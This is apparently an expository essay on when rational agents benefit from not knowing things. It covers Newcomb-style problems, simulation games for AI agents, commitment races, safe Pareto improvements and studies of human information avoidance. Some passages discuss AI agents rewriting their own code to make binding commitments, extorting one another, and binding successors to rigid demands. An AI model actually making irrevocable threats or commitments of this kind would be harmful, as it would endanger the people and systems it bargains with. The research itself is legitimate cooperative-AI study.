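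Demski's agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses the early prices to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and outputs an act. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the later prices. She can still use nearly everything she computes, but the later prices cannot change the policy.

In Drescher's problem, the predictor must have enough computing power to repeat the short first stage, so that it knows which policy the agent chose and can respond to it. The early prices still leave the forecast uncertain, so they can reflect the connection between the forecast and the policy, and the agent chooses to take only B. An earlier post, *predictable exploration*, adds that the agent can use the early market to choose well here because the predictor can be trusted to forecast correctly.

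The predictor can also use estimates instead of proofs. Suppose it fills B if it estimates that the agent is at least 95 per cent likely to take only B. The best policy is to take only B with probability just above 95 per cent, which earns almost $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts money in B in proportion to that probability, each percentage point adds $10,000 to B and loses the agent only $10 on average from box A, so the agent does best to take only B every time.

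The outcome depends on when the first stage ends. Suppose, with invented figures, that the predictor can compute for 10,000 steps and the agent for a million.

| She chooses her policy after | What she can work out by then | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Almost nothing, so her prices are close to arbitrary | Any policy, including a foolish one |
| 100 steps | That the forecast will match her policy | She takes only B and gets $1,000,000 |
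| 100,000 steps | The forecast itself | She takes both and gets $1,000 |

Demski offers no principled way to find the middle row, and calls the method a "dirty trick" for this reason. His results concern what happens as computing time grows without limit, so they don't settle when an agent should stop in a particular case. Whether she pays Omega over a digit of pi also depends on when she stops. She pays if the digit is too hard to compute in the first stage. If she ends that stage earlier, she pays over easier digits too, but she also has to take wilder possibilities seriously. She could use a still earlier stage to choose the stopping point, but then she would have to decide when that stage should end.

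Demski finds that the method handles several other problems. In one, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting but would rather plant than never exist. Once it knows that it exists, it has no reason to plant, but it will plant if it follows a policy chosen before it can infer its own existence. The method fails here if the agent already knows from its starting axioms or its senses that it exists. An agent using the method also refuses to pay the blackmailer who writes about termites, because the early prices show that paying does not change the probability of termites.

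It does not solve a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent occasionally tries an act at random to learn what it leads to. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as one of these experiments, but crossing for any other reason is safe. If the agent could prove that crossing turns out badly, it would cross only as an experiment, and so crossing would turn out badly. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that an agent that can prove this conditional can also prove outright that crossing turns out badly. In Demski's proof sketch, the agent then avoids the bridge except when experimenting, even if it began with sensible beliefs. Stopping the first stage earlier only delays when the agent finds the argument.

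### Paying to see the other player's move

Newcomb's predictor has no stake in the outcome, but in ordinary games both players do, and one may be able to find out the other's move. Young and Belmonte (2020) call these Oracle Games in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*. One player can pay an oracle, which then either reveals the move the other has chosen or stays silent. The more the player pays, the more likely the oracle is to answer.

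In the paper's first example, players A and B each choose option 1 or 2. A wins 1 from B if both choose 1, and 2 if both choose 2. Otherwise neither player wins anything. Without the oracle, each chooses option 1 with probability 2/3, and A wins 2/3 on average. Always knowing B's move would double that to 4/3.

Suppose a payment of x buys an answer with probability √x. A pays 1/9 for a one-in-three chance of an answer and expects 7/9 after the payment. If the same chances cost a quarter as much, A pays 1/16 for a one-in-two chance and expects 15/16 after the payment. B responds by choosing the safer option 1 with probability 7/8. Knowing B's move for certain would then add only 1/4 to what A could win without knowing it. The lower price makes B more cautious, so the information is less useful to A, but A still gains overall.

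A gains because the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) prove in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that the ability to find out an opponent's move never harms a player in such a game. In their model, one player can give up a fixed amount of utility to simulate the other, learn exactly what the other will do, and make the best reply. The model is intended for AI agents, whose source code may be available to the people who deal with them.

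Outside zero-sum games, even a free and voluntary simulation can hurt the player who runs it. In one of their examples, the column player chooses L or R and does better with L whatever row does. Row's best reply to L gives row 2 and column 1. Row's best reply to R would give row 1 and column 2, but column cannot profit from R if row expects L. Once row can simulate, column can play R and count on row to see it and adapt, which leaves row with 1 instead of 2. Row is then in the position of the firm that sees its rival's output before choosing its own. The old equilibrium remains possible when simulation is free, but a small subsidy to row for simulating would eliminate it.

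Both players lose in a game that Kovařík and colleagues call Joint Project. A woman proposes a business to a man. If he agrees, it succeeds, and he puts the profit in an account protected by a random four-letter password. She can then leave the account alone or try to guess the password and take the money. The table gives the payoffs, with each player getting 0 if there is no project.

| | Proposer | Partner |
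|---|---|---|
| He declines | 0 | 0 |
| He agrees and she leaves the account alone | 100 | 100 |
| He agrees and she guesses correctly | 200 | −10 |
| He agrees and she guesses wrongly | −999 | 123 |

There are 456,976 possible passwords, so guessing blindly would go very badly for her. He can therefore safely agree to the project, and both get 100. Now suppose she can simulate him at a cost of c and learn which password he chose. Stealing the money then gets her 200 − c, which is more than the 100 she would get otherwise if c is below 100. If she can run the simulation once the account is open, he expects her to do so and declines. Both then get 0 instead of 100, even though she never runs the simulation. She should be willing to pay up to 100 to lose this ability, provided that he can see it is gone.

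The amount that simulating subtracts from a player's payoff can also be too small in one game and too large in another. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which one player is treated unfairly if simulation never happens and the other if it always does. Either player can walk away, so both profit only when the amount is intermediate.

### When simulation makes trust possible

In the same paper, simulation helps both players when they fail to cooperate only because one cannot trust the other. Alice has $100,000 and can let a company's AI system manage it. If the system cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has instructed it to defect, she loses $100,000 and the company gets $150,000. Without simulation, she expects it to defect and keeps her money in the bank.

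Suppose Alice can spend $7,000 to have a programmer test the system and reveal what it will do. In one equilibrium, the company cooperates 93 per cent of the time, and Alice tests the system five times in six and trusts it blindly otherwise. The company gains $25,000 on average whether it cooperates or defects. Alice expects $16,250 whether she tests or trusts blindly, so the test is worth exactly what it costs her. She does better than she would by keeping the money in the bank only because the possibility of a test changes how the company behaves.

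A cheaper test would not make her test more often. If it cost $1,000, she would still test five times in six, because that rate keeps the company indifferent. The company would defect only 1 per cent of the time, and she would expect $23,750. There is also an equilibrium in which she expects the company to defect and does not test. The 2023 paper proves that if a binding, visible promise by the simulated player would allow both sides to do better, cheap enough simulation would too, except in some games with tied payoffs.

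This assumes that the test reveals the system's exact move. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, suppose instead that it reveals only the probability of each move, because the system draws on randomness that nobody else can predict. In their version, cooperation gains each side $20,000, defection moves $100,000 from Alice to Bob, and the test costs $2,000. Once Alice has paid for the test, she will trust any system that cooperates more than about 83 per cent of the time, so Bob has no reason to offer a more reliable one. But at 83 per cent she gains almost nothing by trusting the system and cannot recover the $2,000. She therefore does not test, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk away.

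The benefit can return if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can also trust Bob partially, so that each gains $10,000 if his system cooperates and she loses $25,000 to him if it defects. She now switches from full to partial trust if the cooperation rate falls below about 88 per cent. Because that switch would cost Bob money, he mostly keeps the rate at that level, where full trust is worth about $5,900 to Alice, enough to cover the cost of the test.

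Not seeing the exact move can be useful. Testing a system that plays rock, paper, scissors at random would show only that it plays each move with probability one third. Likewise, if the proposer in Joint Project could learn only that her partner chooses his password at random, she could not steal the money and he could safely agree. Kovařík and colleagues prove that players are better off with the less revealing simulation in games where cooperation depends on this kind of privacy.

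### When both sides simulate

If two programs each wait to see what the other will do, neither will ever act. Caspar Oesterheld devised a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the simulated action. Two such programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that programs of this kind cannot sustain every outcome that programs comparing each other's source code can. Both methods assume good access to the other program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each program only a belief about its opponent's code.

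The players could instead watch one simulation together. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) first considers a device that shows two agents the same simulation of themselves playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have seen the simulation know that they are the real ones and that nothing they do now can affect what the other has seen, so both defect.

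The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with a 1 per cent chance at each level that the device does not start another. An agent may then be in a simulation itself, however many it has watched. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 5 if it defects while the other cooperates. Each agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection. An agent that defects has a 1 per cent chance of being real and getting 5. Otherwise, the agents watching it will defect in turn, and its real counterpart will get 1. Defecting is therefore worth 1.04 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating.

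Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly. It therefore allows extortion as well as cooperation. For instance, one agent could demand that the other accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations they have watched is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect if it refuses. The agents can cooperate only as long as they cannot tell whether they are real or simulated. If one agent could find out without giving anything up, and the other knew it could, it would therefore do better not to find out.

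## Agents that commit early in order not to learn about each other

The agent in Drescher's problem loses by working out a forecast that the predictor has already made. When neither party has chosen yet, each may want to commit before learning anything about the other's choice. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The "Commitment Races" problem*.

The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The table gives invented payoffs, with hers listed first.

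| | He goes straight | He swerves |
|---|---|---|
| She goes straight | −90, −90 | 10, 0 |
| She swerves | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

Either driver can commit to going straight by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. If one driver sees the other do this while she still has her own wheel, her best option is to swerve, so she gets 0 and he gets 10. If she had thrown hers out first, the payoffs would be reversed.

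Suppose she must decide whether to commit before she can see what he has done. If she waits, she will swerve, and so will he unless he has committed. Let q be the probability that he commits. Her expected payoff is 10(1 − q) − 90q = 10 − 100q if she commits and 5(1 − q) if she waits, so she should commit if q is below 1/19, or about 5 per cent. If each driver's payoff from a crash were −10 instead of −90, she should commit if q was below one third.

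Both drivers may reason this way. If each puts the other's chance of committing at 3 per cent, each expects 7 from committing and 4.85 from waiting, so both throw out their steering wheels and get −90. Observing a little longer would have prevented this, but each chose not to because the first to observe would have had to give way.

### Who counts as first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo discusses agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. He describes them as both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation would suffer too much.

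Among such agents, one commits first if the others learn of its commitment before fixing their own choices. A driver who commits at noon gains nothing if the other driver commits at one o'clock and only then hears of it, as when Schelling's binding letters crossed in the post. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest, and so with a little less knowledge.

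A reader of the essay suggested that a driver could wear a blindfold so that the other driver can't influence her by throwing out his steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out a wheel. But a blindfolded driver still has to decide whether to swerve, and she can rely only on what she already believes. Wearing the blindfold is therefore itself a commitment, and drivers could race to put one on. She could use a scanner to learn whether the other driver has swerved, but then his actions could influence her again.

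Agents may also commit to principles that seem reasonable and still clash. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two artificial agents each resolve to punish bullying, but they define a fair demand differently. One uses bargaining theory's Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

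Suppose two agents have 100 units to divide, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, so each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If the first has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117, and each sees the other as a bully and punishes it.

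People seldom end up in such wars, partly because they find it hard to bind themselves for life. Kokotajlo replies that an artificial agent could bind itself by changing its own code, and could more easily convince others that it had. He does not claim that disaster is the likely outcome, and says he is not certain the problem is big.

### Threats between agents that never meet

Some writers extend the problem to agents that have no contact. Suppose two agents can each predict what the other will do and affect something the other cares about. One could then threaten the other without sending a message, as long as the victim works out that the threat exists.

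The extortionist in the earlier example demands 4 from a victim and, if she doesn't pay, does damage that costs her 8 and himself 1. Let r be the probability that she models him well enough to discover the threat, and c the probability that she pays if she discovers it. As before, he gains by threatening her only if his chance of getting the money, which is now rc, is above one fifth. If she never thinks about him, r is zero and he has no reason to threaten her, so she may give him a reason by modelling him.

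She can also protect herself by thinking about him and refusing to pay, which makes c zero. The table compares her policies against two kinds of extortionist. The first predicts her policy and threatens only if he expects to gain. The second has committed to threatening everyone without checking whom he is dealing with.

| | He predicts her first | He threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| She never models him | 0 | −8 |
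| She models him and refuses | 0 | −8 |
| She models him and pays | −4 | −4 |

Ignorance and refusal protect her equally well, and both are better than paying if fewer than half of the extortionists are of the second kind.

Not thinking about a threat is easier than working it out and then resisting it, because an agent who has never worked out the threat cannot give in to it. Refusing to model the other side also seems to be entirely within her power. A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* argues that either party can break off such an exchange by declining to simulate the other, so it will take place only if both expect to gain.

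However, an agent who declines to simulate someone does not stop him from simulating her. As with the victim who was out of town, her ignorance helps only if he predicts it correctly. She also gives up any bargains she could have found by thinking about agents who mean her no harm. It is hard to avoid a subject without some idea of what is in it, since she learns something about others' likely threats even by reasoning in general terms about what they would gain from making them.

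Thinking and refusing avoids those drawbacks, but only if she is the kind of agent who will refuse. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this in 1984 with a story about two men on a desert island. One always carries out his threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. Then the first man absent-mindedly repeats his old threat to get a coconut, the other ignores it, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational for him to ignore this one.

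The extortionist also has a reason to stay ignorant. If he models a victim who refuses, he learns that threatening her is pointless and gives up. If he commits without modeling his victims, he collects 4 from everyone who would rather pay than suffer the damage. He therefore wants to commit before he learns that she refuses, and she wants to settle on refusing before she learns that he has committed. Neither can bluff, because each may be observing the other's thoughts, and Kokotajlo thinks this puts them under constant pressure to commit before thinking longer.

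One compromise, from the discussion below his essay, is for an agent to go on learning about most things, including bargaining in general, but put off asking what any particular adversary might have committed to until it has adopted a good policy. This protects the agent if general reasoning about bargaining is mostly safe and detailed models of opponents are the main danger. The opponents would also have to be slow or predictable enough for the agent to finish its general reasoning first.

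### Soto's trade-off

An updateless agent follows the policy its starting beliefs rated best, whatever it later learns. In 2024 the researcher Martín Soto argued that this moves the problem into the starting beliefs, even though it may seem to make precautions against learning about other agents unnecessary.

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a 2023 essay by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin, makes the difficulty precise with a version of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who moves first. A normal driver predicts her policy perfectly and responds as well as he can, while a "crazy" driver goes straight whatever her policy is. If the driver goes straight, she cannot tell which kind he is. With the payoffs used above, her two main policies earn the following.

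| Alice's policy | Against a normal driver | Against a crazy driver |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight whatever he does | 10 | −90 |
| Swerve if he goes straight | 0 | 0 |

She would like to score 10 against the normal driver and 0 against the crazy one, but neither of her two policies achieves both. If her policy is to swerve for a car that keeps coming, the normal driver foresees this and keeps coming, and if her policy is not to swerve, she crashes into the crazy driver. Telling the drivers apart would help only if their characters were fixed, because a normal driver who could make himself crazy would have a reason to do so.

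Let p be her starting probability that the driver is crazy. Going straight regardless has an expected value of 10 − 100p, so it is her better policy if p is below 10 per cent. Her decision theory does not specify what p should be. Two updateless agents who each start with p at 5 per cent will both go straight regardless, since each is following the best of these policies by its own starting beliefs, and they will crash if they meet.

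Soto claims that an agent cannot get the full benefit of both learning and not reacting to what it learns. Learning lets the agent avoid crashes by adapting its action to the other agent's, but it also gives the other agent a way to steer it. An agent that does not react cannot be steered, but it relies entirely on beliefs it formed when it knew little.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can influence it. If it doesn't, the agent is still updateless and depends on its starting beliefs.

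Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it reacts to news as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent may look at anything it likes. But it must decide in advance whether to let its actions depend on what it sees, and agents with different starting beliefs will decide this differently.

That answer seems right for an agent whose policy is already complete. But real agents are still working out their policies while they think, and thinking about the other side can change the policy. Garrabrant points out that a weak early self has to direct a more capable later one. This makes the problem worse, because the self that knows least has to decide what to ignore.

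Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. As a program gets better at the board game Go, it beats people more easily but not copies of itself, because the copies improve too. More capable agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a slightly larger share.

Survival pressures might favour either committing early or always adapting. An agent that stakes everything on its early beliefs may not last, like a gambler who bets his whole fortune whenever the odds look good. Agents that always adapt may last longer, unless other agents take most of what they have.

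### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to a party that appears committed. His example is an ultimatum game over $10. If someone demands $6 when he thinks $5 is fair, he accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. The other party then expects slightly less than $5, so they would have done better to ask for $5. Likewise, he accepts a demand for $9 with probability slightly below 5/9. Committing to a demand sooner does not help, because he responds only to its size.

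The same idea works in Chicken. Suppose Alice lets the other driver know that if he commits, she will go straight with a probability just above 5 per cent. Committing then earns him just under 10 × 0.95 − 90 × 0.05 = 5, the payoff he would get if both waited and swerved. A normal driver therefore waits. Against a crazy driver she loses 4.5 on average, far less than 90. If one driver in ten is crazy, this policy earns her about 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 4.05, while both policies in the table earn her 0.

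Occasional refusal makes Soto's trade-off much less severe, at least with these payoffs. Always going straight is better only if fewer than about 5.5 per cent of drivers are crazy, and always giving way only if more than about 53 per cent are.

It also limits the damage when two sides disagree about fairness. In the earlier division of 100 units, the second agent could accept a demand for 67 just under 75 per cent of the time. The first agent would then expect about 50 and the second about 25, and the deal would fail about one time in four. If each agent had instead committed to its own rule and to punishing the other, they would never reach a deal.

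Yudkowsky's answer assumes that the other side can foresee the probability of refusal and will respond to it. Soto points out that an opponent could instead punish anyone with a different idea of fairness, hoping they will adopt its own. Each would then be trying to shape the other's incentives, and both could use the same argument for standing firm. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to avoid contests over who can reason at the higher level. Soto asks why most of them should share that attitude, which is already a view about fairness. Wei Dai, who says he has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

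The disagreement with Kokotajlo is narrower than it looks. An agent that sometimes turns down money to discourage greedy demands is not a consequentialist in his sense, because it does not simply take the best available outcome. He is concerned with agents that are not yet that sophisticated. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that these agents are under pressure to commit early, while they are still liable to make mistakes, so they may become wiser too late.

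### Revising the starting beliefs

Open-minded updatelessness is meant for an agent whose early beliefs left something out. Suppose Alice has never considered that a driver might be crazy. She expects any driver to predict her policy, so she plans to go straight whatever the other driver does. Then the other car keeps coming, and it occurs to her that its driver might be crazy.

A closed-minded agent would keep to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy drivers at the start, had it thought of them, and then follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If Alice decides the probability should have been one half, going straight regardless was worth 10 − 50 = −40, so she swerves. If she decides it should have been 5 per cent, she still goes straight.

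A normal driver can exploit this. If he foresees that seeing his car will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, he keeps coming to make that happen, and she gets 0 instead of 10. He would have swerved if he had known that the thought would never occur to her, so her ignorance of crazy drivers was useful against him until he removed it.

*Open-Minded Updatelessness* shows that an agent cannot always follow the policy it would have chosen with its improved beliefs and also be immune to this kind of exploitation. An agent that put immunity first would drive into crazy drivers to avoid being fooled by normal ones. The essay favors the exploitable version. When the probability is one half, this is clearly right, since she can lose 10 to a normal driver and 90 to a crazy one.

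One objection is that Alice could have reserved some probability from the start for possibilities she had not thought of. A reply published with *Open-Minded Updatelessness* accepts that this would reduce the risk of bad commitments. But when one of those possibilities occurred to her, she would still have to decide whether to judge her plan by her old beliefs or by better ones.

The proposal improves on a plan that ignores everything discovered later, but the trade-off remains, because Alice's revised probability still determines whether she swerves. The proposal also assumes that she can say what her starting beliefs ought to have been, and it works best if those who broaden her awareness usually aren't trying to manipulate her. According to the essay, an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded, for instance if others could predict a closed-minded policy more easily and so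 would take it more seriously.

### Commitments with a waiting period

Another approach changes the rules under which agents commit. Under a proposed protocol called Boomerang, every commitment goes through a shared system that records when it was made. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and the agent that made it can withdraw it before then.

Suppose the period is one minute. One second after the start, Alice commits to going straight, and Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Under the protocol, each sends the system a sealed final decision before the minute is up. Only the party that committed second may make its decision depend on the other's, so Bob can write that he will withdraw if Alice does not. Alice writes that she will stand firm, the system opens both decisions, and Bob swerves.

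The decisions must stay secret, because otherwise Alice and Bob would race to announce that they would never withdraw. To enforce this, the protocol lets anyone who learns a sealed decision early cancel the commitment. Bob therefore has good reason to hide his decision from Alice, even if he would like to intimidate her with it.

A further rule lets the agents improve on the result of a hasty commitment. In the proposal's example, going straight while the other swerves is worth 10, and swerving is worth −20. Bob can offer to stop, declare Alice the winner and pay her 1 if she stops too. She then gets 11 instead of 10, and he gets −1 instead of −20. Alice, who committed first, may make her decision depend on this later offer, so she can give up her commitment without having to trust him.

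The protocol gives agents time to learn about each other before either is bound, whereas the race discourages such learning. But being first is still an advantage, since Alice still wins by a second. Bob could also refuse to withdraw to build a ruthless reputation. Alice could make her decision credible early by stating it in public and paying a reliable third party to seal and submit it without telling her the code.

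The largest assumption is that every agent uses the system and cannot commit more easily elsewhere. Its designer considers getting agents to adopt it the hardest part. Agents that only model each other have no common clock or record, so the system does not help them.

### Making a clash less costly

If agents cannot rule out a clash, they may still be able to agree in advance to make it less destructive. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea grew out of "surrogate goals", which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in a 2017 blog post. An agent with a surrogate goal gives itself something harmless to protect, such as a token, and responds to threats against it as it would to threats against its real interests. The extortionist can then threaten the token and expect the same payment. If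 the victim refuses, she loses the token instead of 8.

Oesterheld later developed the more general idea of a safe Pareto improvement. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defines this as a change in the way agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The change does not shift bargaining power or require the parties to agree on what is fair.

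In Chicken, the drivers could agree that if both commit, they will each accept a loss of 20 instead of crashing. They must still choose whether to commit as if a crash would mean a loss of 90 each. If each commits with probability 1/19, where committing and waiting are equally good, the agreement raises their average payoff from about 4.74 to about 4.93.

That second condition is essential. If the drivers respond to the softer penalty, each prefers to commit as long as the other's chance of committing is below one fifth. If both commit one fifth of the time, they clash one time in 25 instead of one time in 361, and their average payoff falls to 4. The softer penalty leaves both worse off because it makes them more willing to risk a clash.

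Each side must therefore believe that the other will take the softened game as seriously as the original. Bargaining through representatives may help, if each side can instruct its representative to play the softened game exactly as it would have played the original. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rest on commitments others can verify afterwards. It gives efficient methods for deciding, in some cases, whether such an improvement exists, and shows that in other cases the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly.

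A safe Pareto improvement leaves neither side worse off, but DiGiovanni warns that agents may still fail to adopt one. Artificial agents, or the people overseeing them, might already have made commitments that rule it out, or might weaken the other side's reason to agree. Suppose two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, and neither can check what the other has done until later. An agreement to reduce the harm from these incompatible demands would help both, but only if the commitments they made without knowing about each other's allow it.

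A companion guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), sets out a plan for testing whether AI models act or reason in ways that would block such agreements. The plan is at an early stage, and DiGiovanni invites others to collaborate on the next steps.

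## People and agents who avoid information when nobody reacts to it

A man is taking a taxi to a mystery play when the driver threatens to tell him how it ends. The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld discuss this story in a 2008 paper on whether a rational person would ever pay to stay ignorant. The passenger has good reason to pay because, as with the crime novel, knowing the ending would spoil the play, even though the actors will perform it the same way.

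The passenger shows information aversion, which means avoiding information even though nobody else would react to your learning it. He would not want to know the ending even if nobody found out that he knew, whereas the bargainer who refused to see a demand would happily have seen it in secret. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews research on people who, like the passenger, avoid information even when it is useful and free and has no strategic drawback.

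### How feelings about beliefs change the value of information

In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended expected utility theory to include feelings such as anxiety and suspense, which people have before they learn the outcome. In their theory, a person can update her beliefs correctly, foresee how she will feel, choose what is best for her overall, and still turn down free information.

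Suppose a woman has a 50 per cent chance of having an untreatable inherited disease that appears late in life. Until then, her peace of mind depends on p, the probability she assigns to having the disease, and is worth 10√(1 − p) to her. If she stays untested, it is worth 10√0.5, or about 7.07. A conclusive test would make it worth either 10 or 0, an average of 5. The test therefore lowers the expected value of her peace of mind by about 2.07. If knowing would also help her plan her life, and better plans are worth 1 to her on average, the test has a net value of about −1.07 and she declines it. If better plans are worth 3, she takes it.

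Ramsey's graph shows where Good's theorem fails. The curve for an agent's best act can never bend downwards, but the curve for a person's feelings can. This woman loses only about 0.5 when her probability of illness rises from 0 to 0.1, but about 3.2 when it rises from 0.9 to 1. She minds losing her last hope much more than having a first doubt. Savage's point that a person is free to ignore an observation does not help her, because the result would still affect how she feels even if she ignored it when choosing what to do.

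Someone else might find any doubt hard to bear. If her peace of mind were worth 10(1 − p)², it would be worth 2.5 without the test and 5 on average with it, so she would want the test even if it were useless for planning. Belief-based utility can therefore explain both avoiding and seeking information. This is also a weakness, since the theory predicts very little without independent evidence of how a particular person feels.

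In 2003 the economist Botond Kőszegi applied the idea to patients who are too anxious to see a doctor, even though an early diagnosis might help them. Russell Golman and George Loewenstein added attention to the theory. In their account, how strongly a belief affects someone's feelings depends partly on how much she thinks about it, and learning something makes her think about it more. Suppose the woman's distress is 10p multiplied by the share of her attention that the disease takes up, and p is one half. If she is untested and gives the disease half her attention, her distress is 2.5. If a bad result would take up all her attention, her average distress after the test is 5. The test raises her average distress even though, for any fixed level of attention, her distress rises in a straight line with p.

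These people are not ideal agents in the sense used so far, because they enjoy suspense or dread bad news. But they need not be making a mistake, since those feelings are no more irrational than liking music.

### Huntington's disease and falling share prices

A genetic test can show with near certainty whether someone will develop Huntington's disease. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied people at risk over several years and reported in 2013 that few took the test before they had symptoms, although it cost them little. People became more likely to take the test as their risk of having the disease rose.

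Oster and her colleagues also found that untested people made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it chose quite differently. The test would therefore have been useful to many of those who avoided it. The woman in the example is different, because she correctly puts her risk at one half and would plan for both possibilities. To explain their finding, Oster and her colleagues suppose that people hold more optimistic beliefs than their evidence supports, and accept somewhat worse decisions in return for feeling better. If they are right, people avoid the test partly to protect an unjustified belief, so their avoidance involves a mistake in reasoning as well as a feeling about beliefs.

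Avoiding a test is easier to justify when the result would not help anyone decide what to do. Sharot and Sunstein, a neuroscientist and a legal scholar, note that many expectant parents do not want to know what their unborn child's genes might reveal. Bad news might cause despair and confusion without pointing to a clear course of action.

Investors also seem to avoid bad news. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi found in Scandinavian and American records that investors looked up the value of their portfolios more often when the market was rising than when it was flat or falling, a pattern they called the ostrich effect. An investor can read in any newspaper that the market has fallen, so by not looking she avoids only the details. That fits Golman and Loewenstein's account, in which seeing the exact loss hurts mainly because it makes her think about the loss. But people may also look more often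 in a rising market because they are planning to trade, so the records alone do not prove that investors look less often in flat or falling markets out of fear.

An investor may dislike frequent news even if she expects it to be good as often as bad. Suppose her portfolio rises or falls by 1 each day with equal probability, and a loss hurts her twice as much as an equal gain pleases her. If she looks every day, her distress exceeds her pleasure by an average of ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 per day, or 1 over two days. If she looks only at the end of the second day, she sees a rise of 2 a quarter of the time, a fall of 2 a quarter of the time and no change otherwise, so the average difference over the two days is ¼ × 4 − ¼ × 2 = 0.5. The difference is smaller because a gain on one day sometimes cancels a loss on the other before she sees either.

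*Information Aversion* (Andries and Haddad, 2017) presents a model of saving in which investors fear frequent news. They rarely check their portfolios, and do so even less often if they are very averse to risk or if share prices are low or volatile. Andries and Haddad find that these predictions match household behavior.

### Not asking how a choice affects someone else

People may also prefer not to know what their choices do to others. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. One option also paid another participant $1, and the other paid that participant $5. The chooser could click a button to learn which was which. In a separate treatment, choosers knew from the start that A would leave the other person with only $1.

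A chooser who cares only about the two payments has no reason to avoid clicking. Suppose she values a dollar for the other person as much as w dollars for herself. If she knows that A leaves the other person with $1, choosing B costs her $1 and gives the other person $4 more, so she chooses B if w is above ¼. If she does not click, she chooses A, because it pays her $1 more and both options pay the other person the same on average. If w is above ¼, clicking lets her switch to B in half of all cases, which is worth ½(4w − 1) dollars to her, or $0.50 when w is ½. If w is below ¼, she takes A whatever she learns, so clicking neither helps nor harms her.

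Even so, 44 per cent of choosers did not click. The result has held up well. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) covers 14 published studies that used the same design, in which 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 per cent) stayed ignorant. The share ranged from 16 to 73 per cent and exceeded one third in 11 of the studies.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a larger meta-analysis, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants across many variations of the experiment. Forty per cent of participants avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it. Vu gives the shares as 39 per cent when people could avoid it and 55 per cent when everyone received it.

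The same researchers found that people who chose to find out were seven percentage points more likely to be altruistic than people who had no choice about knowing, according to Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. A rough calculation from these averages suggests how the avoiders would have acted if told. Of every 100 people, 55 would be altruistic if told. When they have a choice, about 60 find out, and 62 per cent of those, or 37 people, are altruistic. So about 18 of the 40 avoiders would have been altruistic if told, and the other 22 would have taken the money anyway.

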